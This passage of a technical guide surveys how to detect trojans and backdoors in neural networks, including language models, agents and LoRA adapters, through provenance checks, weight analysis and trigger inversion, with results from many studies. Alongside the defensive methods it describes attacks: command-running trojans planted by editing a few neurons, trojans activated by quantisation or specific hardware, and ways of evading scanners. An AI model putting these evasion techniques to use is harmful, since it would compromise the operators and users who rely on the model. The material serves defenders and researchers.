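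Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model can't learn from the data that the bad behaviour depends on the trigger rather than on the task. Adding clean examples of the same task lets it learn this. The experiments used small models and specially constructed data, and the effect in this experiment was modest. But a developer who tests a supplier's batch by training a model on that batch alone could find no trojan, then create one by adding clean data. Testing therefore needs to cover the full mixture of data that the final model will be trained on.

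### What a hash or a signature proves

Data screening can't reveal a trojan that someone adds after training, so the defender also has to protect the model file. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan that runs commands in an agent's model by editing fewer than ten neurons. In *TrojanMaxxing*, a study from Purdue and Stony Brook universities, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had commercial AI agents make such edits, without any training, to models that interpret images.

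The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint that ETSI's standard requires developers to publish. With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace the file on a download page can probably replace the hash printed next to it. The developer can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the digital signature with the matching public key, provided they got that key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A provenance record covers the model's earlier history too, listing the base model, the data sources, the training code and each later change, ideally with a hash and a signature for every step.

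These checks don't show that the model was clean to begin with. The contractor in the road-sign example could train the trojaned network, hash it, sign it and attach an accurate record of who trained it, and every check would pass. The hash shows that the file is unchanged, the signature shows that the holder of the key approved it, and the record shows what someone has attested about its origin.

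A signature on the weights reveals only edits made after signing. If a developer signs the weights as soon as training ends, and the server checks the signature each time it loads them, the check will fail after any later edit by an intruder or an employee.

Knowing a model's provenance is more useful when the model can be compared with its original. Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs and vendors to compare each model with the base model it claims to come from, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while their trojan changed a few by a lot. This comparison can't expose a trojan that was already in the base model. They also tested a detector that works without the original, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. Dabholkar and colleagues report that an AI agent inspecting the weights flagged all of their trojaned models and no clean ones, though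 they had edited only five different models.

### How a model changes after its scan

A scan applies to one set of weights in one set-up, and operators rarely leave either alone.

Fine-tuning can bring out a trojan that was barely visible before. In the command-line experiments, the attack success rate was low after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which agents work. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the rate for the file-path trigger in the largest model reached 92.0%. Testing the base model's behaviour could therefore reveal almost no sign of a trojan that works in the fine-tuned agent.

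An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so the base model's hash still matches after someone adds one. An operator with one base model and ten adapters has ten more models to test, and another 45 if the software can combine any two adapters.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit format, for example, allows only 16 values in each block of weights, so nearly every weight changes slightly. Suppose three weights are 0.26, 0.26 and −0.52. If their inputs are equal, their contributions cancel. Rounding to the nearest half changes the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the contributions no longer cancel. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could in principle use such differences to keep a trojan inactive in the full-precision file that the buyer scans, but active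 after quantisation.

The same file can behave differently on different machines. In its *Weight2Shell* demonstration (2026), the security company CertiK ran an agent on an Apple computer and on an Nvidia processor, using weight files with matching SHA-256 hashes, and sent it the same greeting on each. The agent opened the calculator program on the Apple computer but only replied politely on the Nvidia processor, because the two systems handle extremely small numbers differently.

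The operator therefore has to test the finished combination of weights, adapters and software on the hardware that will run it. Earlier scans are still useful for rejecting bad models before anyone spends money adapting them.

The set-up also includes the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues point out that a planted command works only if it matches the format the agent's software executes. A trojan that was harmless in one product could therefore work in another.

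The table lists the events that call for a new scan. A full scan here means analysing the weights and testing the model's behaviour. Several of the listed events leave the stored weights unchanged, so a hash check won't reveal them.

| Event | Do the stored base weights change? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases an update, however small | Yes | Full scan, and a comparison with the previous version |
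| Someone fine-tunes the model, even on clean data | Yes | Full scan, after screening the complete data mixture |
| Someone adds or swaps an adapter | No, unless they merge it into the base | Full scan of each combination in use |
| Someone quantises or converts the model | Yes, unless the software does it while loading | Full scan of the converted model |
| The compiler or serving software changes | No | Behaviour tests, and a check of the compiled architecture |
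| The model moves to other hardware, including backup servers | No | Behaviour tests on that hardware |
| The agent gets new tools, a new prompt format or new surrounding software | No | Behaviour tests in the new set-up |
| An intruder gains write access to the weights | Possibly | A hash check against a copy of the hash from before the intrusion, and a full scan if it fails or no such copy exists |
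| A data source turns out to contain poison | No | Behaviour tests aimed at the reported trigger |
| Researchers publish a new kind of trojan or a better detector | No | The new test, on models already in service |

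## Looking for a trojan in the weights of a finished model

Weight analysis classifies a model as clean or trojaned from its stored weights, without running it, so the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger or have any test pictures. Nobody can say in advance what a trojan looks like in the weights, so the defender trains a classifier on networks labelled as clean or trojaned.

### The procedure

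1. Collect reference models, some clean and some trojaned, with the same architecture as the suspect model and, as far as possible, the same task and training method.
2. Turn each reference model into a list of numbers (features), usually computed layer by layer.
3. Train a classifier on these lists. Common choices are logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.
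4. Test the classifier on reference models kept out of its training, and choose a threshold.
5. Compute the same features for the suspect model, and flag it if its score is above the threshold.

The first step takes most of the work. Huster, Lin and colleagues found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) that their detector generally needed about 50 reference models of each architecture. TrojAI supplied such models to its teams, but a buyer would probably have to make them.

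Scanning is usually quick after that. Reese and colleagues report that one team's detector scanned all the models in some TrojAI rounds in about ten minutes. It took more than a day in a round where the team extracted far more features, including eigenvalues for many layers.

### What the classifier measures

A layer's weights can be written as a matrix *A*, which stretches its input more in some directions than in others. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …, and several common features depend on them.

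| Feature | Definition | What a trojan might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | Smallest, largest and average weight, and the standard deviation | Produce a few unusually large weights |
| Kurtosis | How far rare, extreme weights account for the spread | Raise it, for the same reason |
| Frobenius norm, ‖*A*‖ | Square root of the sum of the squared weights | Raise it, if a strong reaction to a small trigger takes larger weights |
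| Singular values | The stretch factors *σ*₁, *σ*₂, … | Add one strong direction that responds to the trigger |
| Stable rank | ‖*A*‖² / *σ*₁², roughly the number of directions that matter | Lower it, if one direction dominates |
| Hessian spectrum | Eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights | Change how sharply the error rises when the weights move |

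For example, a matrix with four singular values of 2 has a squared norm of 16 and a stable rank of 16/4 = 4. If a trojan doubles one of those values, the squared norm rises to 28 and the stable rank falls to 28/16 = 1.75. The Hessian is a borderline case for weight analysis, because calculating the training error requires running the model on data.

The right-hand column is mostly intuition, and one test has already contradicted the intuition about norms. Huster and colleagues compared the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI. The two groups overlapped so much that the average norm distinguished them no better than guessing. But a random forest given each layer's norm separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the individual norms did contain some information about the trojans.

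In weight analysis, the classifier typically finds a pattern that separates the trojaned reference models from the clean ones, but often nobody can explain the pattern. When the classifier flags a model, the defender still doesn't know what the trojan does.

### Why raw weights don't line up

A defender can train a classifier on the weights themselves instead of designing features. A network can have tens of millions of weights, and Huster and colleagues had at most a few hundred models, so they narrowed down the weights in two stages. They kept the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean from trojaned models, then picked the 1,000 most informative weights from these blocks and trained a logistic regression on them.

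This works only if a given weight has the same role in every model, and in networks trained from scratch it usually doesn't. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output. For positive inputs, the units compute 3*x* and 1*x*, and the output is 2 times the first unit plus 5 times the second:

2(3*x*) + 5(1*x*) = 11*x*.

Swapping the two units, along with their connections, gives an output of 5(1*x*) + 2(3*x*), which is still 11*x*. But the first-layer weights have changed from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and the second-layer weights from (2, 5) to (5, 2). A classifier that compares the first weight of each model would find a large difference between two models that compute the same function.

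Training is equally likely to produce any order of a layer's hidden units. A layer with 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and an attacker can also shuffle the units on purpose.

One solution is to sort each layer's weights before comparing models. Both versions of the tiny network then become (1, 3) and (2, 5). Another solution is to compare statistics that don't depend on order. The first layer has a mean of 2, a maximum of 3 and a norm of √10 in both versions. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values either.

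However, sorting loses information. If the unit that computes 3*x* has output weight 5 and the other unit has output weight 2, the output becomes 17*x*, which is a different function with the same sorted weights.

Huster and colleagues tested sorting on models from a 2022 trojan-detection competition, all trained from random starting weights. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that classify German traffic signs. For TrojAI image classifiers, which the test team had fine-tuned from shared pretrained models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 in one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 in another. Fine-tuned models start with their units in the same order and probably keep most of it, so a weight's position is informative. (On TrojAI's own test server, the sorted and unsorted detectors tied at 0.99 for the same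 round, so the harm may be smaller than these figures suggest.)

Another TrojAI team built classifiers that read raw weights and give the same answer regardless of the order of the units. Reese and colleagues report that these classifiers beat hand-designed histograms on one set of small models, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.67. But they needed too much memory to process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

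### Subtracting a clean original

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean model, the defender can subtract the original's weights and analyse only the changes. A weight that went from 0.500 to 0.503 becomes 0.003. The subtraction removes most of what the network learned before fine-tuning and leaves what fine-tuning added, including any trojan.

In principle, subtraction alone doesn't help a linear classifier much, because it shifts every model by the same amount. Huster and colleagues found that it works best with normalisation, which divides each block of changes by its standard deviation. Suppose one supplier's fine-tuning changes three weights by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03, and another's by 0.02, −0.04 and 0.06. The two lists are identical after normalisation, so the classifier compares the pattern of the changes regardless of their size. On TrojAI's question-answering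 models, adding subtraction to an otherwise identical detector raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning may not need any trojaned reference models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) fine-tuned a language model with 270 million parameters to write code. In some versions, a trigger phrase made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, worked out which words the changes affected most, and listed those words on one page next to figures from a few dozen clean fine-tunes. A large language model then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

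The method flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It described the trojan correctly in all 40 cases, whereas a classifier's score can't show what is wrong with a model. When the change of address was described as intended, the method flagged only 1 of the 47 trojaned models.

However, the reader missed all 12 models whose trojan changed a single character of the address, and Bulut couldn't show that it did better than a simple rule-based script reading the same page. The same reader flagged 46 of the 47 when given a comparison of the original and suspect models' predictions on six example tasks, which requires running the models but takes little compute.

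### Large networks with simple tasks

Weight analysis works best on small models when the defender has either many similar reference models or the clean original, whose weights can be subtracted. It tends to be less effective when a large network does a simple task, because the network has spare capacity.

A trojan can be harder to find in the weights of a larger network, partly because the attacker can spread the change over more weights. Suppose the trojan has to raise a hidden unit's total input by 1, and the trigger sets all of the unit's inputs to 1. With 100 inputs, the attacker can add 0.01 to each weight. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker need only add 0.0001 to each, and the norm of the whole change falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A large network also has many weights that its task hardly uses. These can differ between clean models for no important reason, which makes small malicious changes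 harder to pick out. In a small network that needs all its weights for its task, a trojan has to change weights that the task depends on.

TrojAI has some experimental support for this. With the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed, one team's detector became less accurate as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues call the trend plausible but point out two confounders:

- A larger model gives the detector more features, and a classifier with more features needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, which means learning accidents of its training examples.
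- The models of different sizes also had different architectures, and some families, such as ResNet, may show clearer signs of a trojan than others, such as VGG.

The experiment therefore can't distinguish a better-hidden trojan from a poorly trained detector. A cleaner test would use one architecture at several widths, keep the number of features constant and add reference models until the score stopped improving.

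Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models trained to answer questions. Their detector did better on two simpler architectures than on RoBERTa, though architecture is a confounder here too. They suggest building models no larger than the task requires, so that tampering is easier to detect, but few buyers of general-purpose language models could follow that advice.

### Scanning adapters

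Adapters are a natural target for weight analysis because they already store the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. Most adapters for language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 holds 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million, and the change has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

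In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike announces a two-stage check that its researchers developed for adapters. Academic studies of similar scanners report detailed but conflicting results.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, take the changes to four matrices in one layer and compute five features for each:

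- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the changes.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a logistic regression trained on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones without a mistake.

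The new trojaned adapters used the same two triggers as the old ones, though, so the test doesn't measure how well the scanner detects unfamiliar trojans. The scanner raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false positive rate for a given base model could still be as high as about 6%.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) also separated trojaned adapters from clean ones perfectly, using a single number, but the method failed on a larger model. The number is the standard deviation of the norms of an adapter's changes to each matrix, adjusted for matrix size, so it measures how unevenly the changes are spread over the model's matrices. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for trojaned ones (in units of 10⁻⁴), so the AUC was 1.00. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the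 same family, the ranges were 5.78 to 6.32 and 5.73 to 6.42 (in units of 10⁻⁵), and the AUC fell to about 0.65. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the number more than the poison did.

Each size had only four clean adapters. In a third model, from another family, a different norm statistic separated clean from trojaned adapters perfectly, but that test had only six adapters. With six adapters, a feature unrelated to trojans has at least a 10% chance of separating the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle tried several features.

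The two studies' findings also differ on how a trojan changes an adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that features measuring concentration and shape were more informative than those measuring size. Lelle found the reverse in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where measures of singular-value concentration did little better than chance. The studies used different base models, tasks and triggers, so both findings may be correct for the adapters tested. If so, there is no general signature, and a scanner needs new reference adapters for each base model.

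Bulut's method found none of 48 trojaned adapters from the weights, but found 41 when the reader saw the comparison of predictions instead. Lelle's behavioural test, which runs the adapter with a set of short phrases added to the input, also kept working on the 7-billion-parameter model without a new threshold. Analysing an adapter's weights takes very little computation, less than a second of processor time in Lelle's case, so it makes sense as a first check, but an adapter that passes should still undergo behavioural testing.

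### How the procedure goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too few reference models | Near-perfect scores on the training models, much lower ones on held-out models, and large swings when the defender changes which models are held out |
| Hidden units in different orders | An AUC near 0.5 even on held-out reference models, which improves after sorting |
| The wrong original subtracted | Large differences in every layer, where fine-tuning would normally leave small ones |
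| A threshold taken from another set-up | The scanner passes or flags nearly everything. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters caught no trojans at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 |
| Pruning or quantisation after training | Known clean models are flagged once they have been through the same conversion |
| A clean model with unusual weights | A flag, but no trigger when the defender follows up with trigger inversion |
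| Trojans unlike those in the reference set | Good scores on held-out reference models and poor ones on new models, often with high confidence |
| An attacker who knows the detector | Nothing visible, because the trojaned model gets a clean score |

A detector can still work when the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained theirs on small models that classify clothing, all with one kind of trigger, and tested it on models with another kind. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

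In one TrojAI round, however, the test models differed from the training models in both their general make-up and their triggers, and the same team's main detector got an AUC of 0.52. Its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being trojaned. A buyer whose reference models don't resemble the suspect model could likewise get a confident wrong answer and have no way of knowing it was wrong.

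Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their method against an attacker trying to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could train an adapter to spread the malicious change over more matrices or singular directions. They expect this to make the trojan less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

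## Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

Unlike most weight analysis, trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that the defender can inspect. This is an input pattern that makes the model behave as if it were trojaned. The basic method requires the model and some clean inputs, but no reference models.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), set out the best-known version, for image classifiers, and many later methods start from it.

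### The shortest way into a class

Suppose a yellow square makes a trojaned road-sign network read any sign as a speed-limit sign. Making a clean network misread every sign this way would take much larger changes. For each class, Neural Cleanse measures how much of a picture has to change before the network puts it in that class, then looks for a class that needs unusually little change.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern *Δ* is a full-size image containing the trigger's colours. The mask *m* has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture *x* there. The altered picture is

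*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*Δ*,

calculated pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0 keeps its colour, one with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour, and one with 0.25 gets a blend of three parts original to one part pattern. Because the values vary smoothly, the program can calculate which small changes would help most (the gradient) and improve the trigger step by step.

For each class *t*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

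Σ ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + *λ*‖*m*‖₁.

The first term adds up the classification loss ℓ over the clean pictures, and is high when the network *f* doesn't output *t*. The second contains the mask's L1 norm, the sum of its values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight *λ* balances the two terms. If *λ* were zero, the search could paste a speed-limit sign over the whole picture. The program adjusts *λ* during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

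Let *δ*ᵢ be the smallest change that moves all pictures into class *i*, and |*T*| the size of the attacker's trigger for class *t*. The method assumes that

*δ*ₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δ*ᵢ for every other class *i*.

The first part is true of any patch that works on all pictures, because the patch is a sufficient change. The second part is a guess about the attacker and the clean classes, and it can be wrong about either.

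### Finding the odd one out

Suppose the search on a ten-class network produces masks of size 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The outlier test works as follows:

1. Take the median, which is 101.
2. Find each mask's distance from the median: 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 11.
3. Take the median of these distances (the median absolute deviation), which is 6.5.
4. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. This gives 9.6.
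5. Divide each distance by 9.6 to get the mask's anomaly index. For the smallest mask, this is 81 / 9.6 = 8.4.

The usual cut-off is an index of 2, and only unusually small masks count. Here the test flags the class with the mask of size 20 as the attacker's target. Medians work better than averages here because one extreme value hardly moves them. The small mask itself accounts for most of the ten sizes' standard deviation of 25.5, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the average.

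Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, German road signs or faces, and on their clean counterparts. Every trojaned network had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2. In the road-sign network, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place.

The reconstructed trigger matched the original less closely in two face-recognition networks whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The original triggers covered 3,481 and 3,598 pixels, but the search found masks of size 311 and 574, in other parts of the picture, that worked just as well. A defender can therefore have a working trigger without knowing what the attacker's looks like, and may find nothing when searching stored pictures for the reconstructed one.

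### Better guesses about the trigger

Neural Cleanse penalises only the size of the mask, so it can return scattered pixels that look nothing like a sticker. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced TopoTrigger, a method that favours masks in one piece.

The mask can be pictured as a flooded landscape in which a pixel's height is its mask value. As the water falls, peaks appear as islands, and islands later merge. For every island except the most persistent one, the search pays a penalty equal to

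(level at which it appears − level at which it merges)².

If a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 with a ridge at 0.2 between them, the lower peak adds a penalty of (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. The search can reduce this penalty by lowering that peak or raising the ridge. Either change moves the mask towards a single patch, which can have any shape.

TopoTrigger also avoids trying each target class in turn, by searching for a trigger that moves pictures out of their correct class into any other. It repeats the search three times, penalising triggers that resemble earlier results. A small neural network then evaluates the candidates by their size, shape and effect. Training this network requires models labelled as clean or trojaned, so the defender again needs reference models.

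On public models from TrojAI's first four rounds, TopoTrigger's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for Neural Cleanse. In the fourth round, TopoTrigger's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 without the preference for single-piece triggers, and to 0.85 with one candidate trigger instead of three. It fell further, to 0.77, when Hu and colleagues trained the judging network on 25 models instead of 800.

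Other methods drop the assumption that the trigger is a patch. A photo filter used as a trigger changes every pixel, so its mask has to cover the whole picture. Reese and colleagues describe two alternatives from TrojAI. FeatureRE also searches the network's internal features, where a trojan can have a simple form even if it's complicated in pixels. UNICORN learns a transformation of the picture together with the mask and pattern, so a trigger spread over all the pixels may become a simple replacement in another representation, such as the picture's frequencies.

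This flexibility may make detection less reliable. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested UNICORN on networks trained on CIFAR-10. UNICORN's designers had reported detecting 95% of BadNets-style trojans when 5% of the data was poisoned. When 0.1% was poisoned, which was still enough for a working trojan, it detected 54%. It also wrongly flagged 48% of clean models.

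### Words can't change gradually

A pixel's color can change by small amounts, but a word can't change gradually into another word. A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A program can search the space of embeddings, but most points in it don't correspond to any word.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search of the embedding space found a point that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked only 25% of the time. Searching for tokens also failed. The model splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but the search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which had an attack success rate of 70%.

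PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each of 7,000 common words. The model receives a weighted mixture of their embeddings. If "immensity" has a probability of 0.6 and "film" has 0.4, the mixture is 60% one and 40% the other. The program can then raise or lower a word's probability smoothly, and the three parts of "immensity" always move together. The whole procedure is:

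1. For each possible target class, insert two unknown words into clean sentences and adjust their probabilities until the model gives the target answer.
2. Take the 10 or 20 most probable words from each list, and test them singly and in pairs. If any has an ASR above 90%, flag the model.
3. Otherwise, check whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words. Train a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal summary of a sentence whether the word is present. Then compare the classifier's weights with the parts of the summary that most affect the model's answer, and flag the model if the match score is above 170.

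PICCOLO's last step is for long triggers, which a search rarely recovers in full. One TrojAI trigger was a string of seven words, none of which had a high attack success rate alone or in a pair. PICCOLO recovered one of them, "belief", with a match score of 193. The highest score in a clean model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison was 119. On the test models from that TrojAI round, PICCOLO's accuracy was 0.907. It fell to 0.769 without the last step, and to 0.819 when the search used tokens instead of whole words.

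PICCOLO's dictionary limits what it can find. When the triggers came from outside its 7,000 words, it detected only 58% of the trojaned models. With a dictionary of 21,000 words it detected 85% of the same models, but needed more memory.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) searches for trigger words by starting with mixtures of tokens and gradually sharpening them until one token dominates each mixture. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) instead tries single tokens, keeps the best candidates and builds longer sequences from them. It also excludes or penalises tokens that naturally suggest the target class. In a film-review classifier, for example, "wonderful" pushes reviews towards "positive" even without a trojan. But a defender who excludes too many tokens may exclude the trigger as well.

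### Setting up a search

The defender doesn't need many clean inputs. PICCOLO uses up to 20 sentences per class, and Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with 10 pictures per class. The inputs have to be correctly labelled and resemble those the model will receive in use.

Searching every class as a possible target is the safe default, but it can miss a trigger that works on only one kind of input, such as stop signs. To find such a trigger, the defender can run a separate search for every pair of original and target classes. For 43 types of road sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

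**Computing time.** On one graphics processor of the time, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class for a network that recognised 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by running every search briefly, then finishing only the most promising ones and a random sample for comparison. For their largest networks, a full search could take 17 days. Reese and colleagues report that older methods needed an average of 50 hours for an object-detection model (which finds and labels several objects in a picture), while the TrojAI limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method designed for these models, took a few hundred seconds because it concentrated on the most likely pairs of classes and parts of the picture.

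A search for the trigger can settle on a poor solution and miss a better one nearby. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can miss even simple patches for this reason. Running the search from several random starting points helps, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs.

The cut-off of 2 is a convention. A defender who has known clean models of the same kind can check how many of them it flags. If the trigger sizes follow a bell curve, a clean class has about a 2.3% chance of being flagged. With ten independent classes, about one clean network in five would have at least one flagged class.

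### Triggers that the search misses

Large triggers break the assumption that an image needs a much smaller change to be classified as the trojaned class than as any other class. In the German road-sign network, Neural Cleanse stopped working once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. In the 1,283-face network, it could still find triggers that covered 39% of the picture, because images needed larger changes to be classified as the clean classes.

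A trigger can also vary with the input. Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every picture, so it has no good solution if the attacker's trigger differs from picture to picture. Yang and colleagues found that it detected 44% of such trojans on CIFAR-10, 10% on German road signs and none on 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs. In text, some varying triggers are easier to find than they seem. PICCOLO classified at least 90% of models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure, because the attack kept producing the same phrases, such as "when you".

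A search can still detect a trojan with several triggers for one target, since any of them is a small change that produces the target label, but the result is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target, a single run found only one. They needed three rounds of searching and repairing the network to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%.

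Trojans with many different targets can defeat the outlier test even when the search succeeds. Suppose five of the ten classes in the earlier example have masks of size 20, and the others have 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median is now 61, the median absolute deviation is 41, and the small masks have an anomaly index of only 0.67. The test flags none of them, although a person looking at the list would see two groups. In the road-sign network, the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets.

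A trigger trained on one class of picture often works on other classes too, which helps a search that uses pictures from all of them. An attacker can suppress this side effect by also training on triggered pictures of the other classes with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowered Neural Cleanse's detection rate for a small patch from 94% to 48%. Attackers can also train a model to mislead the search. Childress and colleagues cite such "defense-aware" backdoors as a reason not to rely on inversion alone.

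### Clean classes with short ways in

If the smallest mask in the ten-class example had been 80 instead of 20, its anomaly index would have been 2.2, and the test would still have flagged it. Some clean classes also have small masks, because the network needs only a few strong features to recognise them. *Pick your Poison* shows a CIFAR-10 example in which the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looks like an airplane. A person can see that this trigger is false, but other false triggers are meaningless patterns, like many real ones.

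Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged clean models as trojaned in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on German road signs and 90% on TinyImageNet. With a false positive rate of 90%, a flag is almost no evidence that a model is trojaned.

One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second check on every trigger found. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compares the internal features that the trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If two people's faces differ mainly in the nose, for instance, a "trigger" that works by changing the nose is probably an ordinary difference between them. On models from three TrojAI rounds, this check removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms from existing scanners, but increased misses by up to 30%.

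### Ignoring a class's ordinary features

Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) builds a similar idea into the search itself. A search for a change that moves inputs into a class can use the class's ordinary features and, if the class is trojaned, the trigger as well. CSO discourages the search from using the ordinary features, so that mainly the trigger's effect remains.

Excluding ordinary features from the search for a trigger can make a trojaned class easier to find. Suppose each class in a simplified classifier responds to two features, one ordinary and one belonging to the trigger. A clean class has weights of 5 and 0 on these features, and the trojaned class has weights of 3 and 2. For an input of length 1, the strongest possible response is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the trojaned class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search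 can't use the ordinary feature, the strongest responses are 0 for the clean class and 2 for the trojaned class, so the trojaned class stands out.

In a real network the two kinds of feature overlap, so CSO adds a penalty to the search instead of imposing a ban. The penalty grows as the altered picture's internal features become more similar to those of clean pictures from the target class. Ten clean pictures per class are enough to calculate it.

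The penalty can be added to many existing detectors. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for Neural Cleanse with and without CSO, and for MMBD with CSO. MMBD creates an artificial input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the next highest score. It identifies the target class but doesn't reconstruct a trigger that the defender could paste onto other pictures. A trojan counts as detected only if the detector also identifies the right target.

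| Models tested (share of training data poisoned) | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | MMBD + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models correctly passed | 72% | 70% | 96% |
| Small patch (0.1%) | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| Pattern blended into the picture (5%) | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Slight warping of the picture (5%) | 26% | 54% | 88% |
| Different trigger for each picture (5%) | 44% | 74% | 84% |
| Poisoned pictures with correct labels (5%) | 0% | 4% | 76% |
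| Reduced range of colours (1%) | 0% | 18% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only ten models, with five runs on each, so small differences mean little. Yang and colleagues also used about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack worked well, which made trojans harder to find than in most earlier tests.

CSO made Neural Cleanse much more sensitive but barely reduced its false alarms, which still occurred in 30% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 models and 72% on TinyImageNet. MMBD with CSO had far fewer, at 4% and 12%. For now, a defender who wants to see the trigger has to accept more false alarms than one who only wants to know whether the model is trojaned. MMBD with CSO did poorly when the trojan affected only one class of picture, detecting 20% of the warping triggers, compared with 88% when the trojan affected every class.

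An attacker who knows about CSO could try to build the trigger from the target class's own features. One test used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of the trojans.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that classify text. Its token-by-token search recovered triggers better than the other methods tested, with the largest advantage on the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". The comparison excluded PICCOLO from the tests on the other trigger, "mb", because PICCOLO's dictionary didn't contain that token.

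## Scanning language models for hidden triggers

Trigger inversion suits classifiers because the defender can try each class in turn as the attacker's target. A generative language model instead writes text one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the target behaviour could be any text, and a defender who doesn't know it has no objective for the search. The trigger could also be any phrase, and there are trillions of possible phrases of only three tokens.

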